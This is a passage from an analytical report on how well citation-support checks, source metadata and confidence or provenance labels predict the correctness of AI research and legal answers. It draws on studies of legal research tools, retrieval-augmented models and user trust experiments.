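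The table doesn't prove that reading prevents errors, because the models chose when to open a page. Qwen3-8B, the least accurate on direct questions, opened no pages in 76.0% of its searches, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b. A smaller experiment by Walters and colleagues, on 50 sports claims, is more informative. Gemma 4 31B accepted an outdated claim 14 times out of 50 when it had to find the right page among the search results, but never when the page was in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16, so a label that assigns higher confidence when a page was opened would be less reliable for a weaker model.

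### What a support check would catch

Some of the questions asked for sources. For these, Walters and colleagues counted how often the page cited for the answer contradicted it:

| | Page contradicts the answer | Page does not contradict it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answer | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| Current answer | 6 | 688 | 694 |

A check that rejected every contradicted citation would flag 33 of the 727 citations, 27 with outdated answers and six with current ones. It would miss another six with outdated answers. The share of citations with outdated answers would fall from 4.5% overall to 0.9% among those that pass the check. The AUROC is about 0.90. Because there are so few outdated cases, the share that the check catches (82%) could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 91%.

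The check worked less well when the models had to find one outdated line in a list of otherwise true statements. The cited page contradicted the claim in 53 of the 91 cases where the model failed (58%) and in 7 of the 485 where it succeeded.

These results favor support checks, but the conditions were unusually good for them. The web pages were mostly up to date, while the models' memorized information was not, so answers from memory disagreed with the pages and a support check could catch them. In the PayPal case, the model cited an outdated article, so a support check would presumably have passed the answer. The answer might even have received a High provenance label, since the article was on the company's own website and directly addressed the question.

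The check in the table was also more careful than is practical for most products, because a person read every citation before it counted as contradicted. An ordinary support check also rejects pages that don't mention the claim, which would produce more false alarms. The test covers only out-of-date answers, so the table doesn't show how often the check would catch other errors, such as those a model might make by misreading a current page.

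Walters and colleagues call a citation "unfaithful" when the cited page contradicts the answer. In this report, that is a failure of citation support, not of citation faithfulness.

### Support rates in current systems

A support check is most useful as a warning when most correct answers pass it. In Walters and colleagues' test, more than 99% of the citations for current answers passed. Citations from many research assistants support their claims much less often. If a check rejects 40 of 100 citations and only 10 of the 100 cited claims are false, at least 30 of the rejected citations are for true claims.

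DeepTRACE found rates in that range or worse. In its six detailed cases, between 31.4% and 79.1% of citations supported their statements. It also measured the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported, even counting sources that were listed but never cited in the answer. That share was 12.5% for GPT-5's research mode and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, and its judgments correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). They also left out the roughly 15% of pages they couldn't open, so some statements counted as unsupported may have had support on those pages. They call an answer "overconfident" if it takes one side of a debate in very confident language, whether or not it is wrong.

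A warning that a source doesn't support a claim can mean that the claim is unfounded or that the citation is wrong, and the usual reason differs between systems. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another before one of them writes the report. The sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit. The researchers traced each failure to the agent responsible. In MS-Agent's reports, about 11% of the failures were claims with no basis in what the agent had read. Most of the others were citation mistakes, such as citing an internal note instead of the source document. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the failures were unfounded claims, often a made-up statistic with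 a real source attached.

Citation support can also improve without any change in report quality. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's main agent not to use uncited information, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of questions, while a standard score for report quality stayed at 52.6. Conversely, *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a study in which compressing the retrieved text damaged citation support more than the answers.

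*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports support and completeness scores from TREC, an evaluation series organized by the US standards agency NIST. For support, assessors read the first document cited for each sentence and gave one point for full support, half a point for partial support and none otherwise. For completeness, they counted how many of the vital facts each answer stated in full. The overview presents the two sets of scores separately, but they can be compared for the 20 systems that have both.

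The rank correlation between support and completeness for these 20 systems is about −0.04. The system with the best support (0.84) had the lowest completeness (0.06), and the most complete system (0.39) had a support score of only 0.36. An answer can get a high support score by saying little and staying close to the source's wording. The comparison is rough because the assessors judged support on 17 questions and completeness on 22. It also doesn't test correctness, since false statements don't lower an answer's completeness score.

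The track also shows that an automated support check can score systems too high. GPT-OSS 120B ranked the systems in much the same order as the human assessors but gave most of them higher scores. It gave the most complete system 0.50, compared with the assessors' 0.36, and another system 0.68, compared with their 0.41. A designer who used human judgments to set the cut-off for a High label, then applied it to this model's scores, would label too many answers High.

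Whether cited sources support a system's claims may not depend on whether it found the right sources. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write short reports on 63 research questions. The model received either papers cited by a published study of the question or whatever the search returned. When it saw 1,500 characters of each paper, the cited source supported 58% of its claims in both conditions. With only 400 characters, the figures were 37% for the papers from the published study and 45% for the search results. A second automated judge also found that more text helped, but its results for the two conditions matched less closely. A label based on support would have rated both sets of reports about equally.

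The rates in these studies are not directly comparable, because each counted something different:

| Study | Systems | Measure | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models | Claims that their cited page supports | 39–77% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 6 public assistants | Citations that support their statement | 31–79% |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | More than 50 TREC entries | Average support score, judged by people | Below 0.05 to 0.84 |
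| Hirsch and colleagues | 3 open-source research systems | Sentences needing a citation that have a supporting one | 7–59% |
| Chaganti | 1 small model | Cited claims that their source supports | 37–58% |

None of the five studies compared support with the correctness of the answers, and Chaganti notes that accuracy was not measured. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an older study of question answering found a correlation of 0.45 between correctness and support, which means that each accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

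### Citations attached after the fact

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 57% of citations were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model already had an answer and then looked for a document that seemed to fit. For example, a model trained on the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a document that says so without having used it. The answer and citation would look the same if the document had been the source.

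"Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions" tested Command R+, a model built for RAG, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset. After the model answered a question, the researchers added a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, they counted the citation as post-rationalized, because a bare phrase does not support any claim. This happened in 12% of cases when the altered document was random, in 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

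The experiment shows that the model sometimes cited a document merely because it contained matching words. The altered documents were designed to attract false citations, so the result doesn't show that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have taken an answer from a proper source and then cited the altered document as well. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and relied on assumptions about how that model works.

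Later work on Llama 3.1 8B supports the idea that models cite by matching words. Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's citations depend heavily on whether the same name appears in both the question and the document, and that this process can run alongside answer generation. They tested only one model, on simple questions.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often answers come from memory. They took a fact, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that repeated the original value must have relied on memory. Across six models, this happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify. The rates depend on how far they moved the date. For Qwen2.5 14B, the rate was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% when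 it was more than a century off.

The answers from memory had citations about as often as the answers that followed the passages. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had one, compared with 93% to 98% of the others.

Abbas and colleagues also found that the support check they tested could not tell the two groups apart. With Qwen2.5 7B, a standard model for judging whether one text entails another had an AUROC of 0.532 on the cited passages, no better than chance. They argue that no support check could work, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is plausible for unaltered documents, but in this experiment the passages no longer contained the original date. A careful reader would have noticed the mismatch, as the people checking citations for Walters and colleagues did. The result also shows that some automated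 support checks miss a wrong date, which is a serious weakness if a label depends on them.

The experiment also illustrates why a right answer can have an unfaithful citation. The original dates were normally true and the replacements were false, so models were usually right when they ignored the passages and wrong when they used them faithfully. The reverse was true in Walters and colleagues' test, where the pages were current and the models' knowledge was out of date.

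Faithfulness thus predicts correctness only to the extent that the documents are more reliable than the model's memory. Suppose 10% of a system's citations are unfaithful, and its answers are right 90% of the time when they come from the documents and 50% of the time when they come from memory. A label that identified every unfaithful citation would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.65. If answers from memory were also right 90% of the time, the AUROC would be 0.5, even though the label would still identify the source of every answer.

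In practice, no one can reliably identify answers that come from a model's memory. The best methods in Abbas and colleagues' comparison measure how the probability of the disputed word changes when the passages are added to the model's input. They separated these answers from the rest with an average AUROC of about 0.79, which was too low to make flagging individual citations worthwhile. Abbas and colleagues point out that these methods detect what the model had already learned, and a model may have learned a fact and still take it from the document.

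The distinction between answers from memory and answers from documents is also not always sharp. Walters and colleagues examined the inner layers of three open models that had read a player's current page but still named his old club. The page did influence two of the models, in which the new club ranked above the old one in some earlier layers and fell behind it in the final layers.

Disagreement between the retrieved passage and what the model learned in training might be a more practical warning sign. In about a quarter of Abbas and colleagues' cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave the altered date from the passage, added the date from its training and wrote that the source seemed wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this. Such a warning doesn't establish which date is right, but it gives the reader a reason to check, which a citation alone would not.

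## Cases where a correct-looking source is misapplied

A cited document can be genuine, on topic and accurately summarized, and still not settle the question. The bank page with last year's fee and the article in the PayPal example were both misapplied in this way. The best-documented cases are in law, because the force of a legal text depends on facts outside it, such as which court wrote it and how later courts treated it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025), a Stanford-led study of commercial legal research tools, collects many examples.

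### Five ways to misapply a source

The source may be out of date. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, about the constitutional test for abortion laws, it cited a genuine case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That case describes the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. (This was a trial question, which the study's results don't include.)

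The source may concern a person or concept with a similar name. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. Magesh and colleagues think the search matched the judge's name to that of the plaintiff, William Luther. In another answer, the tool used a source defining moral turpitude to explain the "moral wrong doctrine", an unrelated concept that concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts.

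The source may apply to a different place or situation. A question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule led Lexis+ AI to a case about deadlines in tax court. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practice guides written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders can be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. The guide it cited does give a ban as the federal rule, but adds that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had found the ban unconstitutional. (The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, two months after the test, so the same answer would later have been right.)

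The source may lack the authority that the answer gives it. Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.*, a California ruling on vehicle searches, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The words appear in the court's opinion, but the court was describing an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant. A retracted medical paper creates a similar problem because its text still reports the finding.

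An answer can also cite the right source but draw a conclusion the source doesn't support. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a bank does not recover any of the money it lost on a fraudulent loan merely by taking over the collateral. AI-Assisted Research cited *Robers* for the opposite. Other answers slightly overstate what the source supports. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that states a 30-day deadline for appeals and cites the federal rule that contains it. The rule is real and on topic, but the answer is too broad because some cases have other deadlines, such as those in which the federal government is a party.

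The table shows what each signal behind a provenance label would probably be in each case. Nobody computed such labels for these answers, so the entries are inferences based only on what each signal measures.

| Problem | Match, coverage, directness | Citation support | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or version | High | High | Compare the period when the text was valid with the date in question |
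| Wrong person or thing | High | High, if the check ignores identity | Compare full names, dates or product codes |
| Wrong scope | High | High | Compare the source's jurisdiction or patient group with the user's |
| Overruled or retracted | High | High | Look up later rulings or retraction notices |
| One party's argument | High | High, if the check only looks for the words | Identify whose statement it is |
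| Unwarranted conclusion | High | Low, if the check is careful | Compare the exact claim with the whole passage |

*Lopez* itself shows that *Arturo D.* is no longer good law, and the Practical Law guide mentions the Fifth Circuit's ruling, so a support check that covered enough of each source would have caught both errors.

### Error rates in the Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. They wrote or adapted 162 and took the other 40 word for word from a legal benchmark and a bar exam course. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers put the questions to the tools in spring 2024 and graded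 every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false, or if it was right but cited a source that did not support it. The source had to support the answer legally, so a document from the wrong jurisdiction failed even if the answer repeated it exactly. This standard is stricter than an ordinary support check. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations, as incomplete.

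| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated answers involving inapplicable authority | Hallucinated answers involving a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% | 49% |

For comparison, GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

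"Inapplicable authority" means that the tool relied on a document from the wrong jurisdiction or court, a document about the wrong statute, or an overruled case. Multiplying the columns gives a rate of roughly 6% to 8% of all queries for each tool. It was not necessarily the only cause, since one answer could have several.

Magesh and colleagues meant the questions to be hard, and they do not offer their rates as an estimate for lawyers' everyday queries. Their standard also penalizes long answers, because one false statement is enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Still, hallucinations were only slightly more common on the trickier questions about particular jurisdictions or times than on general research questions.

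### The vendors' replies and later tests

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, first objected that the Stanford researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for research it was not built for, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The company said the right tool was AI-Assisted Research, though it had turned down three requests for access to it. It then granted access, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

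Thomson Reuters then replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. In those tests, two lawyers grade each answer to a real-world research question, and a more senior lawyer settles disagreements. The company suggested that the study included types of questions its customers rarely ask, which may explain part of the gap. Incomplete answers explain another part, but excluding them raises Westlaw's accuracy in the study only to 56%. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes a legal blog's complaint that the vendors have not published their internal data, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets of questions.

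LexisNexis also said that its own data suggested far fewer hallucinations, and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after most of the testing. It stood by its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations", explaining that a link lets the user review the reference. A link of that kind shows that the document exists, but not that it supports the answer or applies to the question. (The company's website meanwhile promoted the study's finding that Lexis+ AI had beaten its competitor, in LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.)

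The most useful reply was *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) by Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product. Dahn wrote that customers worry at least as much about real cases that don't fit the question as about invented ones. He argued that an answer with an error can still save time by pointing to the right law, and that ordinary research habits catch most mistakes. But he conceded that when an answer is entirely wrong, "simply reviewing cited sources does not always resolve the issue".

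*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Westlaw and Lexis+ AI functions that survey the law of all 50 states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw answered yes far too often, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the states that had the provision in question. Asked whether Alaska may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, Westlaw wrongly answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the law.

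These accuracy figures may be somewhat too low. The reference answers came from a US Department of Labor survey that had gaps. When Afane and colleagues corrected the reference answers for STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools. They also had to shorten the background to each question to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit.

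The testing company Vals AI found more favorable results. In July 2025, three legal research tools scored 78% to 81%, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and human lawyers scored 69%, according to LLRX. LLRX does not list Westlaw or Lexis+ AI among the tools tested. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the test covered only general legal research and that accuracy dropped by 14 percentage points on surveys of several jurisdictions.

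AI systems still struggled with changes in the law in at least one recent test. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 contract-law cases. They scored between 80% and 100% on established rules about forming a contract, but 70%, 60% and 50% on ten cases that depended largely on a 2018 amendment to India's Specific Relief Act. Their wrong answers tended to follow the law as it stood before the amendment. Ten cases is a small sample, and the errors could have come from the models' memory rather than from outdated sources.

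### Whether support checks notice a misread case

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted that his briefs contained legally wrong content from Westlaw's newer AI tool, CoCounsel. The briefs included three invented quotations and misrepresented two cases that a database lookup would have confirmed were real. One brief stated that an appeals court had reversed a sentence that had been lengthened because the defendant led a criminal group, but the court had upheld it. The other case did overturn such a sentence, but over how to count participants, which was unrelated to the appeal (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

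*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions another such case after Farris, from October 2026, in which someone had copied propositions from a Westlaw AI tool into court filings without checking them. The paper also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker includes citations to invented cases, so it doesn't show how often people misapply real ones.

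An automated support check should catch a misread holding, because the cited text contradicts the answer or doesn't address it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested how well current models do this. He took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and made some of them wrong by substituting another case or changing only the page number. Each model then used the legal passage and the text of the cited page to judge whether the citation supported the claim.

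On court opinions, the 14 model configurations caught 95% to 100% of wrong citations when the cited case was replaced with a random one, and 74% to 93% when it was replaced with a case cited nearby in the same opinion. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. Verma found that models often accepted a wrong page because it was about the same topic.

The stricter models also rejected more valid citations. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but rejected 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4% of the valid citations but missed 63% of the wrong pages. Treating each model's yes or no as a two-level label gives an AUROC of roughly 0.58 to 0.74 for telling wrong pages from valid citations. This is useful, but much less reliable than a reader would expect from a High label when the topic is right and the passage is wrong.

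The errors in this test were artificial. A neighboring page sometimes supports the same claim, and legal analysts who reviewed 23 of the citations from court opinions agreed with the intended answers 88% of the time. Some apparent misses may therefore have been correct. Telling the models to check the cited page specifically raised the share of wrong pages they caught in court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also produced more false alarms.

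### Unsupported and misapplied statements in medicine

Suppose a parent asks for the dose of a medicine for a small child, and the assistant gives a figure with a link to a hospital's page that lists it as the adult dose. The page supports the figure, but the assistant has misapplied it. A support check would catch a dose that didn't appear on the page but would pass this one. The misapplied dose could be more dangerous than an unsupported one because a parent who glanced at the source would find the figure there.

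*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. Answering the third requires knowing the source's study design, date, patient population and institutional authority. The article acknowledges that no existing study validates this framework.

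SourceCheckup, the best-known test in this field, checked whether the sources that models cited supported the medical statements in their answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that working links did not ensure that the sources fully supported an answer, even for models that used retrieval. A measure of support cannot count the parent's adult dose as an error. The article also describes an audit that graded the accuracy of five chatbots, but its prompts were adversarial, so its error rates may not apply to ordinary questions.

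### Retrieval-state lock-in

If a system searches again and gives the same answer, that may look like confirmation. Julka uses the term retrieval-state lock-in for cases where it isn't, because each search returns the same defective result. In the notation used earlier, if one set of passages $c^*$ dominates, then

$$p(r \mid q) \approx p(r \mid q, c^*)$$

Asking again then tests only how much the model's answers vary when it reads those passages, not whether the passages were the right ones. In the Osireion example, the search kept returning material on the neighboring temple's pharaoh. Lock-in can also occur when the search keeps returning nothing and the model gives the same wrong answer from memory.

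In Julka's stress test on clinical questions, the system could search only its knowledge graph, with its usual fallbacks disabled. Disagreement among five sampled answers then had an AUROC of 0.23 for identifying errors, so wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones. On 196 questions, this was 0.52 lower than with the fallbacks. The 95% interval for the drop is wide, from 0.28 to 0.73, partly because the normal system made only 12 errors. All 48 unanimous wrong answers came from searches that found nothing. When the search found something, the AUROC was 0.79.

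There is less evidence on wrong passages. In a similar stress test on questions that combine several facts, 20 of 130 unanimous errors came from coherent but wrong material, and the AUROC was 0.65 where the search had found something. With the fallbacks on, the unanimous errors mentioned earlier (42% of all errors) numbered 141 across six datasets. The logs include search outcomes for 89 of them, and the search had returned material in all 89. That fits lock-in on wrong evidence but doesn't prove it, since a model can also misread good passages the same way five times. The samples are also small. One of 12 errors was unanimous in the clinical dataset, and 18 of 27 were in another.

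Drawing more samples may not help much. When Julka drew 20 answers per question instead of five, ordinary vector search still gave the same wrong answer every time for 68% of the questions it got wrong on one dataset.

Checks on the passages and the graph flagged 134 of the 141 unanimous errors (95%), but they also flagged most right answers. Of the roughly 560 answers in the more consistent half of each dataset, only 86 passed both checks, so the checks flagged about 85% of them. A check on evidence cannot catch an error when the wrong evidence supports the answer. A wrong answer to a question about the Baltic Cup passed every check because the samples agreed, the passages supported the answer and the graph contained a path to it.

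### Dates, jurisdictions and citator status

One possible fix is for labels to use better information about their sources. Legal databases record the date and court of each decision, and their publishers run citators, services in which editors track how later courts have treated a case. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) names Shepard's from LexisNexis, KeyCite from Westlaw and BCite from Bloomberg Law. These services use colored flags to warn lawyers when a later court has, for example, overruled a case, criticized it or found that it did not apply to different facts.

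Such information works better as a veto than as one more term in a weighted sum. If jurisdiction has a weight of 0.2, a passage from the wrong state that is otherwise perfect still scores 0.8, which could easily earn a High. A designer could instead multiply:

$$L = S \times D \times J \times A$$

Here $S$ is the support score. $D$ is 1 if the source was valid on the relevant date, $J$ is 1 if it applies in the user's jurisdiction, and $A$ is 1 if it still has authority on the point at issue. Each is 0 otherwise, so one failure makes the label zero.

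Nobody appears to have tested how well such a label predicts correctness. The Stanford study offers indirect evidence, because Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had access to KeyCite markers. In the answers they graded, Magesh and colleagues never saw the tool cite a case with a red flag, KeyCite's warning that the case is no longer good law on at least one point. But they repeatedly saw it state a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing it. One answer about the powers of equity courts relied on a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue, and the decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out the flagged ones. If so, a label computed from the remaining citations would be High even though the answer still contained the outdated rule.

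Citator flags also describe whole cases, not the claims that an answer takes from them. *Reynolds* appeared with a positive Shepard's symbol because no court had overturned it, but the older standard it described was the problem. Conversely, a case with a red flag may still be good law on the point that the answer uses, and a veto based on the flag would then mark a right answer Low.

Even perfect metadata would leave many errors undetected. If a label had caught every hallucinated answer that involved inapplicable authority, the share of queries with an uncaught hallucination would have fallen from 33% to about 25% for Westlaw, and from 17% to about 11% for Lexis+ AI. Most of Westlaw's remaining errors would have been reasoning errors that no date or flag reveals, such as reversing a court's holding or attributing a defendant's statement to the court.

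The check also requires details from the user to compare with the metadata. A person who asks how long they have to appeal may not mention the state, the type of case or whether the government is a party, and a parent may not give a child's age or weight. A system could prompt the user for the missing detail and withhold a High label until the user provides it.

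## Experiments on how users read citations and confidence labels

Even a label that separates right answers from wrong ones is useful only if it changes what readers do. Experiments on this measure two different things. Trust is how accurate or believable people say an answer is. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time. If people accept a share $a_R$ of its right answers and a share $a_W$ of its wrong ones, the share of questions they get right is

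$$0.5 + \frac{a_R - a_W}{2}$$

A label that raises both shares by ten percentage points increases trust, but people make exactly as many mistakes as before.

### Citations as an implicit label

Readers may take a citation as a sign that an answer is sound, so citations can act as confidence labels even when the system displays none. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people who were roughly representative of US adults. Each participant read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One randomly assigned group saw the answers with links to sources, and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7.

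The links raised average trust by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. The gain in trust is less certain than the main analysis suggests, because it treats each participant's nine ratings as independent. When Li and Aral reshuffled whole participants among the groups, a difference this large came up by chance 3% of the time.

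They also report that even invalid links raised trust. In some answers they had replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, and trust was only 0.02 points lower, which could be chance. But the text and any other links stayed the same, so a participant who trusted such an answer was not necessarily mistaken. An unplanned error in Google's answer on how governments fight inflation is more telling. The answer listed higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics, and inflation was one of them.

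In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 people ask ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered each in up to three sentences, and the researchers then added zero, one or five citations that had played no part in producing the answer. Some participants got relevant pages, found by searching the web for the answer's text, and others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

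In Ding and colleagues' experiment, trust on a scale from 1 to 10 averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. Ding and colleagues say trust rose even with random citations, but they don't report a test of that increase. By a rough calculation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so random citations may have had no effect.

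Participants checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, and Ding and colleagues suggest that doubt led them to check. Seeing a poor source could also have caused the doubt, and the data don't show which explanation is right. Participants who had checked a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less.

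Neither experiment compared right answers with wrong ones. Both measured trust, and neither can show whether the extra trust was deserved.

### A color code based on sources

Li and Aral gave another group the same answers without links but with some statements highlighted. Participants learned that green meant Google Search had found similar content and orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. Li and Aral describe the highlighting as the AI's confidence in its own conclusions, but the explanation participants read was about sources. The highlighting is therefore close to a provenance label, although they chose by hand which statements to color.

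Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.18. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers both whether confidence is high or low. Their design can't establish this, because no answer had only green highlighting. Some answers had both colors and others had only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower for orange alone than for both colors. If between a third and a half of the answers had only orange, those with both colors would have lost less than 0.05 points of trust compared with plain text, and most of the overall loss would have come from the orange-only answers.

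Participants also spent about five seconds less on each page with highlighting, whereas links had added about six seconds. The highlighted answers had no links, so this doesn't show that warnings discourage checking in general. The loss of trust may have been partly justified, because the researchers used orange for claims for which they found conflicting evidence online. The experiment measured trust only through ratings, so it doesn't show whether participants relied on the answers appropriately.

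### What people think "confidence" means

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment. In the interviews, they showed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 several designs for a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. The designs expressed confidence as a word (high or low), a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase such as "reliable sources agree".

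All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. Warren and colleagues point out that someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check less than someone who reads it as "85% likely to be correct".

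One participant took a percentage to suggest how accurately the answer reflected "what the source said". This interpretation is the closest to what a provenance label means. Someone who interpreted the label this way would understand why an answer labeled High can be wrong, but only if they also considered that the source might be wrong or out of date.

Most participants preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, though some found them vague without an explanation of where they came from. "High confidence" was often enough for simple questions, but for a question about a drug, one participant wanted to see a number, and wanted it to be 100%. Participants also disagreed about how many sources an answer needs, suggesting anywhere from one credible source to at least ten.

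One design did explain that the confidence rating came from the quality of the sources. Participants tended to prefer that this explanation appear in an expandable line within the chat rather than in a pop-up. They also wanted to see the relevant excerpt from each source. Warren and colleagues did not test whether such an explanation changes how people understand the label, which a vendor of provenance labels would most need to know.

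In the survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, and 77% said so about legal matters. About 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, mostly by looking things up online or reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. The survey relied on self-reports, whereas the experiment by Ding and colleagues recorded behavior and found that fewer than half of the participants who saw citations checked any of them.

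### Words, percentages and source icons compared

For the experiment, 5,151 US adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. It showed an answer about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and the wrong starting dose was five times the right one. Below or within the answer, participants saw one of the following:

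- the words "high" or "low" confidence
- the same words in a more prominent chat bubble
- 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence about how far sources or experts agree
- nothing

The researchers set the confidence levels themselves. High and low levels appeared with both right and wrong answers, so the level gave no information about correctness.

The format made little difference. People rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5, and trusted it slightly more with a plain label (by 0.13 standard deviations) or source icons (by 0.16) than with a percentage. Trust did not differ significantly between any other two formats, including the version that showed nothing. Judgments of accuracy did not differ significantly between any two formats.

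The level of confidence had a clearer effect, though also a small one. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The two effects were additive, so people rated wrong answers marked high about as accurate as right answers marked low. There was no sign that moving from 30% to 85% influenced ratings more than moving from "low" to "high".

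The version with icons and a sentence was closest to a provenance label. At the high level, the plant answer began "Plant experts agree". At the low level, it ended with a warning that not many sources gave the same instructions. People rated this version highest for providing enough information to judge the answer (3.50, compared with 3.34 for the chat bubble), even though the sentences came with both right and wrong answers and so could not have helped anyone judge.

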